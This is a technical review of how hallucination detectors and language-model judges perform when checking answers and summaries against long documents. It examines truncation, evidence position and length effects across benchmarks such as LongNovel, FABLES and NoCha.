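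Truncation may have removed the answers themselves. Each input contains the document, the question and the answer, in that order. If the software cut each sequence at the end, most of the 320 long inputs would have contained no answer for the detector to label. Only 17 inputs, or 5%, fitted without truncation, and the baseline's recall was 5.6%. These similar percentages suggest that truncation removed the answers, but the explanation doesn't fit exactly. If the detector caught about half of the errors in those 17 answers and none elsewhere, its recall would be nearer 3%. Recall of 5.6% would require that the detector caught almost every error in the 17 answers, that those answers contained an unusually large share of the errors, or that some inputs lost only part of the answer.

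Published code examples don't resolve the question, because they handle the input differently and both demonstrate the new detectors, not the baseline run. The example on the model's page joins the document, question and answer into one string and sets the software to truncate it, which by default removes the end. The example on a page for a related model by llm-semantic-router passes the document and answer as two separate texts, so the software normally shortens the longer one and keeps the answer.

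A third explanation is that LettuceDetect was never trained on inputs anywhere near 8,000 tokens and may label almost everything as supported at that length. The cause matters to users because lost answers would be a software fault that a developer could fix in minutes, while a detector that flags almost nothing on long inputs would need retraining.

The comparison covers only one alternative to reading the whole document. The paper argues that checking by chunks often fails on real documents, but its experiments include neither chunking nor retrieval. Three 8,000-token windows would cover the average document in the test, and a detector that checked each one and combined the results might have closed much of the gap.

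### Accepted length and usable length

A model can accept more text than it can use. Liu, He and colleagues tested this by having the extended encoder predict a hidden token from evidence elsewhere in the input. After ordinary training, accuracy dropped sharply once the evidence was more than 1,000 tokens away. With their masking and penalty, the encoder remained reliable up to about 2,000 tokens, but neither version did well at distances of 4,000 or more.

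The team's model based on a multilingual encoder shows the same limit more starkly. vLLM Semantic Router's *mmBERT-32K-YaRN* page lists these results for finding a distant token:

| Distance to the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 to 2,048 tokens | 100% |
| 4,096 tokens | 0% |
| 8,192 tokens | 0% |

The page also reports 100% accuracy at every position in a 16,000-token text when the test doesn't control how far away the useful evidence is. A network can pass that test using only nearby words, so a long input isn't enough to make something a long-context test.

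These distances are hard to reconcile with the truncation test. The answer comes last, so if the evidence were spread evenly through a 17,500-token input, only about 11% of it would be within 2,000 tokens of the answer and 23% within 4,000. Yet the detector had a recall of 0.55. Predicting an exact token may be harder than noticing a conflict, so the probe may understate the usable range. Or the detector may have caught some inserted errors without using the evidence, for example because they didn't fit the rest of the answer. Rerunning it with the documents removed, or replaced with unrelated ones, would distinguish between these explanations.

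Distant evidence gets lost partly through dilution. For each token, an attention layer assigns weights to the other tokens, and these weights add up to 1. Suppose the relevant token gets 1,000 times as much weight as each irrelevant one. Its share is then 1,000 / (1,000 + *n*), where *n* is the number of irrelevant tokens. That is 33% with 2,000 of them, 5% with 20,000 and 0.5% with 200,000. Real networks have many attention layers and can learn to weight relevant tokens much more heavily, but they need training examples in which distant text matters.

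Extending the range also risks making the model worse on short inputs, but the loss here was small. On RAGTruth, the new detector's token-level F1 was 0.53, against 0.62 for the larger LettuceDetect. Most of this gap probably comes from model size, since the larger LettuceDetect has more than twice as many parameters. The smaller LettuceDetect, which is about the same size as the new detector, scored 0.56 on tokens, and the new detector slightly beat it on whole answers (76.6% to 76.0%).

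### Prompting a language-model judge

Large language models accept whole contracts and novels without this kind of surgery. A developer gives one the source, the answer and instructions, and software reads the verdict from its reply. Kovács and colleagues trained a small model of this type, with 2 billion parameters and a limit of 32,768 tokens, to succeed the original LettuceDetect. The page for LettuceDetect's *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b* gives its full prompt, which has these parts in order:

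1. a definition of a hallucinated span as text in the answer that the source doesn't support, with the source as the only trusted evidence
2. three categories of error (contradiction, invented reference and unsupported addition) and a list of subtypes
3. an instruction to copy each unsupported span exactly and return the spans as structured data, or an empty list if there are none
4. the user's question, the source and, last, the answer

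Software then finds each copied span in the answer and highlights it. On a test set covering code, tool output and ordinary documents, this model's F1 for marked text was 0.69, compared with 0.64 for an encoder limited to 8,192 tokens. It scored higher on every type of source. The two models also differ in size and design, and Kovács and colleagues don't separate the results by input length, so the higher scores don't show that reading longer inputs helps.

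Much larger judges without special training did far worse on answers containing code. A 550-billion-parameter model had an F1 of at most 0.22, mainly because it flagged correct code that wasn't in the source. A prompt tailored to the task raised its precision only from 0.11 to 0.13. On documents such as Wikipedia articles and research papers, a 120-billion-parameter judge reached 0.60 to 0.67 with the general prompt. So a definition of "supported" that works for prose may fail when the answer is supposed to contain something new.

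The developer must also choose whether to judge claims one at a time or together. Checking 20 claims one at a time against a 20,000-token contract means submitting more than 400,000 tokens, while one joint prompt needs little more than 20,000. But if a judge only lists errors, like the one above, its output doesn't show whether it skipped a claim. *FineVerify* (2026) offers a compromise by putting several statements in one prompt and requiring a separate label for each: supported, contradicted or not found.

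Joint checking saves even more work when the judge has to search for evidence. *EAVer* (2026) describes a checker that handles a whole answer as one task and reuses evidence across related claims. This checker averaged 3.42 searches per answer, compared with 35.9 to 103.7 for checkers that worked claim by claim. Between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links the claim-by-claim checkers retrieved were repeats. These systems search external sources, not one document, but claims about the same contract would overlap in the same way.

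It also matters whether the claim comes before or after the document in the prompt, because most language models process text from left to right, and each token's representation depends only on what came before. If the claim comes first, the model can process every clause of the document in light of it. Putting the document first lets software process it once and reuse the result for every claim, which avoids much of the extra computation of judging claims one at a time. Some developers put the instructions or the claim both before and after the document.

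If software cuts an overlong prompt at the end, an answer placed last is cut first. A judge that returns an empty list when it finds no errors would then appear to approve an answer it never received. A developer can prevent this by reserving space for the answer, truncating only the document and telling the user that it was truncated.

A judge that accepts the full prompt may not use all of it, and its accuracy can vary with the length of the input and the position of the evidence. For this reason, *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about very long documents, records which pages contain the evidence. Without that record, a researcher looking at a wrong answer can't easily tell whether the model missed the right page, used the wrong one or ignored a condition in the question.

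### Quoting before the verdict

Asking for evidence gives the user something to check, but a quotation can influence the verdict only if it comes first, because a language model writes its reply one token at a time. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models relied on hidden cues in the prompt without mentioning them in their explanations. A judge that writes its verdict first could similarly pick a quotation to fit a decision made on other grounds. *FineVerify* asks for the label before the snippet, although it also instructs the model to base the label on the documents.

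*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) separates the two tasks. A model answering clinical questions supports each claim with a verbatim quotation from a guideline, and a judge compares the claim with the quotation. The judge sees only the question, the claim and the quotation, and is prompted to reason before giving a verdict. A contradiction on any point outweighs support on the others. If the judge can't decide between two verdicts, it has to choose the less favourable one.

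This arrangement lets the judge read a few dozen tokens instead of a whole document, but it also makes the judge as likely to miss exceptions as a retrieval-based checker. If a model quoted the ban on disclosure to support the false claim about employees, the judge would probably accept the claim. Asking a long-context judge for the strongest passage on each side of the claim would reduce this risk. Users would still have no quotation to check when the verdict is "not mentioned".

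Software also has to check that the quotations appear in the document. When *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) had language models highlight the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles, some of the returned text was not in the article, because the model had paraphrased or possibly invented it. An exact text search catches this with little computation. The models also tended to highlight too much. If a judge quotes half of a contract, it has probably included the right clause, but the user still has to read through half the contract to find it.

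### Searching in several steps

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge model limited to the text in its prompt may lack what it needs for a verdict, and should be able to reread files or gather more evidence. For a long document, this means giving the judge tools to search the text and open parts of it.

*EvoIn* (2026) includes instructions for an agent that checks faithfulness. The agent first counts the document's lines and reads the whole document if there are 120 or fewer. Otherwise, it searches for several variants of the key terms and reads the lines around each match. Even without this rule in its instructions, the fine-tuned model read short documents in full before searching in 88.3% of the relevant test cases, compared with 66.4% for the base model.

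An agent can use what it has just read to choose its next search, which a single retrieval step can't do. In the version of the contract whose exception refers only to clause 4 and Schedule B, a search for the claim about employees probably finds only the ban. The exception doesn't need to resemble the claim, because the agent can find it by searching for other mentions of "Clause 4", then search for "Schedule B" to find the list of staff.

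The agent still has to decide when to stop. The checker in *DeepFact* (2026), which verifies research reports against web sources, keeps searching until it judges the evidence sufficient or runs out of budget. In the contract, an agent could judge the ban alone sufficient and stop there, which would be the same mistake a single search makes. It has to read the rest of the document before it can conclude "not mentioned".

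The model that wrote the answer may already have read the whole document. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) attaches a small classifier to a middle layer of a language model to predict whether each token the model writes is unsupported. No second model has to process the source, so the check adds little computation no matter how long the document is. But the paper's dataset uses questions with retrieved passages instead of whole documents. Also, if the model overlooked an exception while writing, its internal state may contain no sign of the error.

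## What experiments that vary document length show

When a document grows, three things can change at once: the amount of irrelevant text, the number of passages that resemble the relevant one but don't apply, and the number of passages needed to judge a claim. If the example contract doubles to 40,000 tokens, the new pages may contain a technical annex unrelated to the claims, a second agreement with a similar termination clause that doesn't apply, or further conditions on termination, so that a checker needs four clauses instead of one to judge the same claim.

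Longer documents can lower a checker's accuracy in several ways. Unrelated text makes the evidence harder to find, the checker can mistake similar text for the evidence, and extra conditions make the judgement harder. Neither Luna's loss of accuracy on longer contracts nor the truncation test by Liu, He and colleagues shows which of these was responsible.

### How much evidence a longer document calls for

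In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a document an answer uses. They took 1,000 samples from each of seven datasets for training models on long inputs. Each sample has a document, a question and an answer. A language model went through every chunk of the document, marked the passages that support something in the answer and linked them to the answer's sentences. Software then counted the passages.

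The median answer used five. The amount of evidence grew far more slowly than the document:

chunks with evidence ∝ (chunks in the document)^0.15

The number of chunks with evidence grew as document length to the power 0.15, so a document ten times as long had only about 1.4 times as many. If an answer draws on five chunks of a 20,000-token document, a similar answer about a 200,000-token document would draw on about seven. The exponent ranged from roughly zero in one dataset to 0.34 in another, where a document ten times as long had about twice as many chunks with evidence.

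In these datasets, almost all of the extra length is text the answer doesn't need. This favours retrieval, because the number of passages to find stays small. It hurts the maximum rule, because nearly every added chunk is another chance to find false support.

These results may not hold in real use, because language models wrote most of the samples and 82% of the questions ask for a single piece of information. A summary of a whole book draws on much more of its source, and a claim that something is absent depends on all of it. The study also counted evidence for whole answers, so it doesn't show how much evidence a single claim needs.

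### Padding with unrelated text

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) kept the evidence the same and varied the amount of unrelated text around it. They took claims labelled as supported or refuted from three fact-checking datasets (HOVER, FEVEROUS and ClimateFEVER). For each claim, they joined all the evidence into one block and padded it with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas to a total of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. They placed the block at 11 evenly spaced positions from the start to the end of the text. Five open models judged the claims.

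The researchers also gave each model the claim alone, and the claim with its evidence but no filler, because a model may judge a claim correctly without evidence. Adding the evidence raised accuracy by at most 0.08 on ClimateFEVER and 0.10 on HOVER, but by 0.14 to 0.20 on FEVEROUS, so FEVEROUS is the best test of whether the models use the text. The table shows accuracy on FEVEROUS, with ranges from the worst to the best of the four lengths.

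| Model | Claim alone | Evidence, no filler | Evidence at the start | Evidence in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.52–0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.83 |

Filler did almost no harm to the two largest models when the evidence came first. All five models did worse in at least some cases when the evidence was in the middle. Nelson Liu and colleagues had described this pattern for question answering in *Lost in the Middle* (2023), and the paper's title became the pattern's usual name. One exception was Qwen3-32B, which scored between 0.70 and 0.81 with the evidence at the very end, slightly below its range for the middle.

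Averaged over all positions, accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew. The two Qwen3 models were exceptions. Both did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. With the evidence in the middle, both did best at 16,000. Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the dip may come from how the models distribute attention or how their developers trained them. A test at only two lengths could have shown these models getting better or worse, depending on which two the researchers picked.

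Adding filler could also lower a model's score below what it got with no evidence. This happened to Llama-3.1-8B at every length when the evidence was in the middle. On ClimateFEVER, Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 from the claim alone, but as low as 0.33 when the evidence was 80% of the way through the prompt. Judging from the published recall figures, one of the two labels covers roughly 30% of that dataset, so a model that always gave the rarer label would score about 0.3. Qwen3-8B may have defaulted to one label when it couldn't find the evidence. A third label, "not found", might have prevented some of these errors.

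The design leaves out much of what makes real documents hard to check against. Text about llamas is easy to tell apart from evidence on almost any other subject. The evidence is joined into one block, so the model doesn't have to gather it from different parts of the text. Every prompt also contains the evidence, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can recognise that a document never mentions a claim.

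The losses that Pavlíček and colleagues saw when their checker searched all of Wikipedia suggest that similar text is probably more harmful. But that experiment changed which passages the model received, not how many.

### Moving documents at a fixed length

Position can matter even when the length and content stay the same. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o as the checker. The study combined eight sets of summaries with human faithfulness labels, covering news, meetings, government reports, scientific papers and short stories. The average source length ranged from 767 to 7,644 words across the sets.

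Five of the sets have sources made up of several documents or sections. The researchers ranked these parts by similarity to the summary, then put the most similar ones at the start, middle or end of the source. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Dataset | Original order | Most relevant first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 57.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Chemistry papers | 63.4% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 59.7% |
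| PubMed papers | 80.1% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| MultiNews | 52.2% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| DiverseSumm (news) | 57.4% | 55.0% | 55.4% | 56.5% |

Wan and colleagues' table only weakly supports their conclusion that GPT-4o shows a lost-in-the-middle effect as a checker. Averaged over the five sets, accuracy is 61.7% with the relevant parts in the middle, compared with 63.3% at the start and 63.1% at the end. But the middle is strictly the worst position in only two sets.

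The paper measures sensitivity to order by the largest change from the original order, whether better or worse. The largest change, 7.8 points on MultiNews, is an improvement. That set has 90 summaries, so if half of them are faithful, that is about seven more correct verdicts. Order clearly affects some verdicts, but these figures don't establish which order is best.

Document order can't affect a checker that judges each document separately and takes the highest score. Wan and colleagues recommend this method for that reason, although it can't combine evidence from two documents. With GPT-4o, it averaged 63.3% over the eight sets, compared with 64.1% for reading everything at once. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck also reached 63.3% with this method, but 59.6% when it cut the sources into fixed-size chunks, so splitting at natural boundaries may help.

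The eight sets also show why comparing different datasets reveals little about the effect of length. GPT-4o, given the full source, scored 52.2% on the set with the shortest sources, 80.1% on the PubMed papers (3,299 words on average) and 57.4% on the set with the longest. The sets also differ in the kind of text, the models that wrote the summaries and the labelling rules, and together these differences affect the scores more than length does over this range.

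### Longer and longer stretches of novels

*LongNovel* varies the length of the source but keeps the type of text and the labelling method the same. Its test set has 200 summaries of passages of about 16,000 tokens, 200 at 32,000, 100 at 64,000 and 100 at 100,000. Half of the summaries at each length contain hallucinations.

1. They divided 29 Chinese novels into units of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. One annotator summarised each unit, and two others revised the summary. For English, they used book chapters that already had human summaries.
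2. Software joined consecutive units until they reached the target length, and joined their summaries in the same order.
3. Gemini 3 Pro compressed the joined summaries to 900, 1,000, 1,200 or 1,500 words, with longer summaries for longer sources.
4. To make hallucinated versions, other language models rewrote human-written summaries, inserting up to three of eight kinds of error, such as a wrong name, number, cause or order of events.
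5. To include natural errors, the researchers also had three models write summaries themselves. Two stronger models scored these against the source, and a third made the final decision.

Two annotators compared 204 of the test summaries with their sources, and their agreement score was 0.90. To test a checker, the researchers gave it the full source and the summary and asked for a consistency score from 0 to 5. They counted scores of 0 to 2 as "hallucinated".

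This design changes more than length. A longer passage adds both unrelated scenes and similar ones, because the same characters meet, fight and travel again. In one example, an emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion while another 70,000 march to a different war. The summary wrongly gives the emperor 70,000 troops, but a DeepSeek-v4 model gave it full marks.

The evidence behind each claim probably grows too, although the paper doesn't measure this. From the shortest to the longest setting, the source becomes about six times as long but the summary becomes only 1.7 times as long, so each word of the summary covers nearly four times as much text.

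The table shows balanced accuracy, with the published 95% confidence intervals for the two longest settings.

| Model | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 (0.59–0.77) | 0.670 (0.58–0.76) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 (0.61–0.75) | 0.670 (0.60–0.74) |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 (0.58–0.71) | 0.680 (0.61–0.75) |
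| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 (0.73–0.88) | 0.740 (0.65–0.82) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 (0.76–0.90) | 0.830 (0.75–0.90) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.525 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The researchers counted any reply without a valid score as an error, so the zeros for Llama-3.1-8B don't mean that it judged every summary wrongly. They read the invalid replies and found that the model had repeated itself or written a new summary of the novel instead of checking the one it was given. A program that passed every summary would score 0.5, so a score well below that suggests missing verdicts, which a developer can easily detect.

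### Whether accuracy really declines

The paper concludes that performance trends downward with length for commercial and open models alike. Its own results support a weaker claim.

Four of the first five models in the table scored lower at 100,000 tokens than at 16,000, but only DeepSeek-v3's score fell with every increase in length. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and then stayed level. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 64,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-v4-flash improved. The seven open models without fine-tuning all scored lower at the longest length than at the shortest, but none had started above 0.59, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

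The test sets are also small. The next table gives the change in balanced accuracy from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, with an approximate 95% range calculated from the published rates and the number of summaries. It also shows how often each model passed a faithful summary and caught a hallucinated one.

| Model | Faithful passed | Hallucinated caught | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
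| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% → 66% | 75% → 68% | −0.085 (−0.19 to +0.02) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 93% → 98% | 58% → 36% | −0.085 (−0.17 to 0.00) |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 96% → 98% | 59% → 38% | −0.095 (−0.18 to −0.01) |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% → 70% | 77% → 78% | −0.045 (−0.15 to +0.06) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 84% → 84% | 73% → 82% | +0.045 (−0.05 to +0.14) |

Only the range for DeepSeek-r1 excludes zero, and it barely does. The true ranges are probably wider, because the calculation assumes the summaries are independent, but neighbouring passages from the same novel overlap by about half. The data are compatible with a moderate decline for most of these models and with no decline for several, but they rule out a collapse. When length increased sixfold, the five models' scores fell by an average of about five points. Newer versions of all five have since been released.

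As sources got longer, the kind of mistake changed more clearly than the overall score. On longer sources, DeepSeek-v3 and DeepSeek-r1 accepted almost all summaries and missed nearly two-thirds of the hallucinated ones. GPT-5.2 caught as many hallucinated summaries as it did on shorter sources, but wrongly flagged more accurate ones. A developer who knew only that accuracy falls with length couldn't tell which kind of error to guard against.

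Some of the false alarms may come from the longer summaries. If GPT-5.2 had a fixed chance of a false alarm for each sentence and passed 80% of faithful 900-word summaries, it would pass 0.80^(1500/900), or 69%, of faithful 1,500-word summaries, even if source length had no effect. It actually passed 70%. The match may be a coincidence, because the same calculation gives 74% at 64,000 tokens, where the model passed 82%. To separate the effects of summary length and source length, the researchers would need summaries of equal length for every source length.

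### What matters more than length

Some other choices in the experiment had larger effects than length, including where the summary went in the prompt. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.680 with the summary after the novel and 0.400 with it before. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 0.740 with the summary after the novel and 0.710 with it before. Putting the novel first, which is cheaper when checking many claims, was at least as accurate for every commercial model tested both ways. Qwen3-8B, however, did better with the summary first at the two longest settings.

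Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the score raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance from 0.670 to 0.750 at 100,000 tokens but lowered DeepSeek-v3's performance at every length.

Training made the largest difference. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score at 100,000 tokens from 0.480 to 0.760, above GPT-5.2's, although the training sources were no longer than about 32,000 tokens. This suggests that a checker can learn the task on moderately long sources and apply it to longer ones. But the same rewriting method produced the errors in the training and test data, so the model may partly have learned to recognise traces of the rewriting.

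Qwen3-8B scored only 0.577 at 16,000 tokens when trained without the deliberately inserted errors, compared with 0.773 after the full training, which fits this explanation. But it still scored 0.710 at 100,000 tokens, so recognising traces can't account for the whole improvement.

GPT-5.2 also detected some kinds of error better than others, identifying 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. A checker can often test a number against one sentence, whereas checking the order of two events may require comparing distant chapters. This gap, measured across all lengths together, is much larger than the change in the model's performance with length, so scattered evidence may be a greater obstacle than length.

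### Why retrieval hurt one model and not the other

*LongNovel* also tests a method that it calls retrieval-augmented generation at the two longest settings.

| Model and method | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3, whole source | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-v3, retrieval | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.2, whole source | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.2, retrieval | 0.830 | 0.750 |

The method differs from ordinary retrieve-then-verify. It divides the summary into segments of about 75 characters, extended to complete sentences, and matches each one to a place in the novel by embedding similarity. The matches can only move forward through the novel, following the order of events. The judge scores each segment against a wide window around its match. The average input was still 36,000 to 38,000 tokens with the 64,000-token sources and about 59,000 with the 100,000-token sources. If a segment fails,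 the judge checks it again against the whole novel. If any segment fails both checks, the summary fails.

The search removed less than half of the text, and a missed passage couldn't cause a false alarm by itself because the second check used the whole text. The larger change was replacing one verdict per summary with dozens under the strict rule. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v3 passed 98% of faithful summaries when it judged them whole, but only 16% with this method. GPT-5.2 still passed 80% with this method.

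A 1,200-word summary has about 60 sentences. If each sentence is a segment and the errors are independent, a checker that passes 16% of faithful summaries has a false alarm rate of 3% per segment, and one that passes 80% has a rate of 0.4%. A modest difference between the two models on single segments therefore becomes a large one on whole summaries. The paper gives a similar explanation, and DeepSeek-v3 improved when the researchers made the segments longer. The experiment mainly adds evidence about aggregation rules, and it doesn't show whether a narrower search would help or hurt on long novels.

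### Choosing the better of two answers

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tests newer models as judges. It compares ordinary language models with decision models, which answer fixed questions about a text by giving probabilities rather than generating text. In one of its benchmarks, LongRewardBench, the judge reads a long context and picks the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy by context length on the items that fitted within the smallest decision model's limit.

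| Judge | 4,000 (59 items) | 8,000 (59) | 16,000 (48) | 32,000 (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% |

At 4,000 tokens, the two decision models were about as accurate as the larger judges, but at 32,000 they scored 20 to 24 points below GPT-5.6. Fast, inexpensive judges may therefore lose more accuracy on long inputs, and Subramanian suggests retrieving the relevant passages before using the smaller ones. The lengths up to 32,000 tokens had only 41 to 59 items each, so a ten-point difference between two lengths could be chance. At 64,000 tokens there were only nine items, too few to support any conclusion.

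As in the Llama-3.1-8B results, some scores in the full comparison count missing verdicts as wrong. The decision model d1-ultra scored 0% at 64,000 tokens because its input limit is 32,000 tokens and its provider rejected the requests. Across all lengths, it was right on 73.8% of the items it answered.

Choosing between two responses is also easier than checking grounding. If one response has an obvious fault, a judge can pick the other without verifying it, and the better response may still contain unsupported claims. The results are a useful sign of how well judges handle long contexts, but the percentages can't be taken as their accuracy at checking grounding.

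### Long answers as well as long sources

The length of the answer can affect a checker even if the source stays short. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, compared language-model judges' scores with human scores for the groundedness of answers based on retrieved text. They grouped the answers as short, medium or long. For all three judges they examined in detail, agreement with the human scores was lower on the long answers, and it fell the most for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

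The human scores partly explain this. Annotators gave 0 to severely ungrounded answers, 1 to moderately ungrounded ones and 2 to fully grounded ones. Short answers mostly received a 0 or a 2, while many long ones received a 1, presumably because a long answer has more room for a few errors among correct statements. A judge can tell a 0 from a 2 more easily than a 1 from a 2. Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave a 2 to long answers that annotators had scored lower.

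Li and colleagues built a system called Jury-on-Demand to work around such weaknesses. For each answer, it uses features such as length and vocabulary to predict which of ten judges are likely to agree with people. It then averages the scores of the best few, giving more weight to the judges it predicts will be more reliable. On groundedness, its agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten. It chose Gemini 2.0 Flash less often for long answers. Choosing better judges reduced the problem, but the combined score still became less reliable as answers grew longer.

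Much longer answers also differ in other ways, and in one benchmark the task influenced agreement with experts more than the length of the text did. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, collected reports, surveys, stories and analyses averaging about 9,250 tokens, with expert judgements of their quality or correctness. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the experts on 71% of comparisons of the structure of scientific surveys and 78% of comparisons of their content, although the median survey has about 36,000 tokens. It agreed 60% of the time on whether a reasoning analysis had reached the correct answer, and the median analysis has only 1,700 tokens.

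## What comparisons with human labels show

In *LongNovel*, software inserted many of the errors that checkers had to find. Researchers can also test checkers on mistakes that language models make on their own, using labels from people who know the source. Such labels are expensive because hardly anyone will read a 120,000-token novel to check one summary.

### Readers who had already finished the book

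Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *FABLES* by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. Fourteen readers covered 26 books averaging about 121,000 tokens. Five language models summarised each book, and nearly all the books were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. Each book took about 11 hours and cost $200.

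The researchers then tested automatic checkers on 723 claims about seven of the books. Readers had labelled 69 of these claims unfaithful and 654 faithful. In each test, a language model judged one claim at a time, using either no evidence, the readers' own quotations, five passages of up to 256 tokens from a keyword search, or the whole book. The published results are F1 scores for each label, and the counts in this table were calculated from them.

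| Evidence and model | Unfaithful caught (of 69) | Faithful flagged (of 654) | F1 on unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, GPT-4 Turbo | 55 | 534 | 0.17 |
| Readers' quotations, GPT-4 Turbo | 57 | 315 | 0.26 |
| Five passages, GPT-4 Turbo | 41 | 219 | 0.25 |
| Whole book, GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 48 | 0.39 |
| Whole book, Claude 3 Opus | 41 | 31 | 0.58 |

Retrieval had only a slightly higher F1 than the 0.17 a program would get by flagging every claim. When GPT-4 Turbo was given only five passages, about 1% of a book, it flagged a third of the faithful claims. With the whole book, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors. Claude 3 Opus caught as many errors as retrieval did, with a seventh of the false alarms. It cost about $1.48 per claim, nearly as much as the $1.65 for human readers.

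The result for the readers' quotations is surprising, because the readers knew where the evidence was. The quotations were short, though, and often had "he" or "she" where the claim had a name. Unlike a person who has read the book, a checker needs the surrounding text to understand them. Even a search that always found the right sentences would therefore not be enough without the text around them.

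About 75% of the unfaithful claims that the whole-book checkers passed required combining evidence from several parts of the book, compared with 63% of claims overall. Some claims had no specific passage as evidence. One reader remarked that the only accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book.

Kim and colleagues left partly supported claims out of the test because labeling them is more subjective. Such claims outnumbered unfaithful ones in all five models' summaries, so a checker in ordinary use would have to judge many borderline cases that the test doesn't cover.

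### Pairs of true and false claims

Karpinska and colleagues had readers write most of the claims in NoCha, the dataset presented in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. Each of its 1,001 pairs has a true claim about a novel and a false one about the same event or character. In an example on the NoCha website, a character in a novel studies a "reagents key". The true claim is that she can't work out what type of portal it opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning.

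A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and it gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. Guessing would score 25%, and always answering "true" would score zero. The best model in the 2024 tests, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of its pairs right, and no open-weight model did better than guessing. Pair scoring makes results look worse than the measures used elsewhere do. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 76.7%, since it labelled 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones correctly.

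The researchers also gave GPT-4o excerpts from a keyword search, averaging 285 words each, instead of the book.

| Text given to GPT-4o | Pairs correct | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 28.2% | 33.7% | 90.0% |
| 25 excerpts | 44.1% | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| 50 excerpts | 49.7% | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Whole book | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |

The last row covers only the 617 pairs whose books fitted within GPT-4o's input limit. On a shared set of about 350 pairs, the gap was similar, at 51.0% with 50 excerpts and 58.2% with the full book. As the model received more text, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. GPT-4 Turbo showed the same trade-off in FABLES.

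For 121 of the pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book a reader would need to check them. One or two sentences were enough for 12%, a single longer passage was enough for 40%, and 48% required reasoning over the whole book. The six commercial models averaged 59.8% on the pairs that needed a sentence or two, 47.6% on those that needed a longer passage, and 41.6% on those that needed the whole book. With 50 excerpts, GPT-4o got 73% of the sentence-or-two pairs right and 41% of the whole-book pairs, though the 73% is a rough figure because it represents 11 of only 15 pairs.

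Four of the books are short-story collections, so the models could judge the same claims after reading either the relevant story alone or the whole collection, about 129,000 tokens. Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection. Scores fell less for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT-4 models, and changed little for the two Gemini models. Extra text can therefore lower scores substantially even when the evidence is all in one story, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

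The models sometimes gave faulty explanations for correct verdicts. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read. Among correct verdicts, 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's contained errors. One GPT-4o explanation quoted a sentence that appears nowhere in the book.

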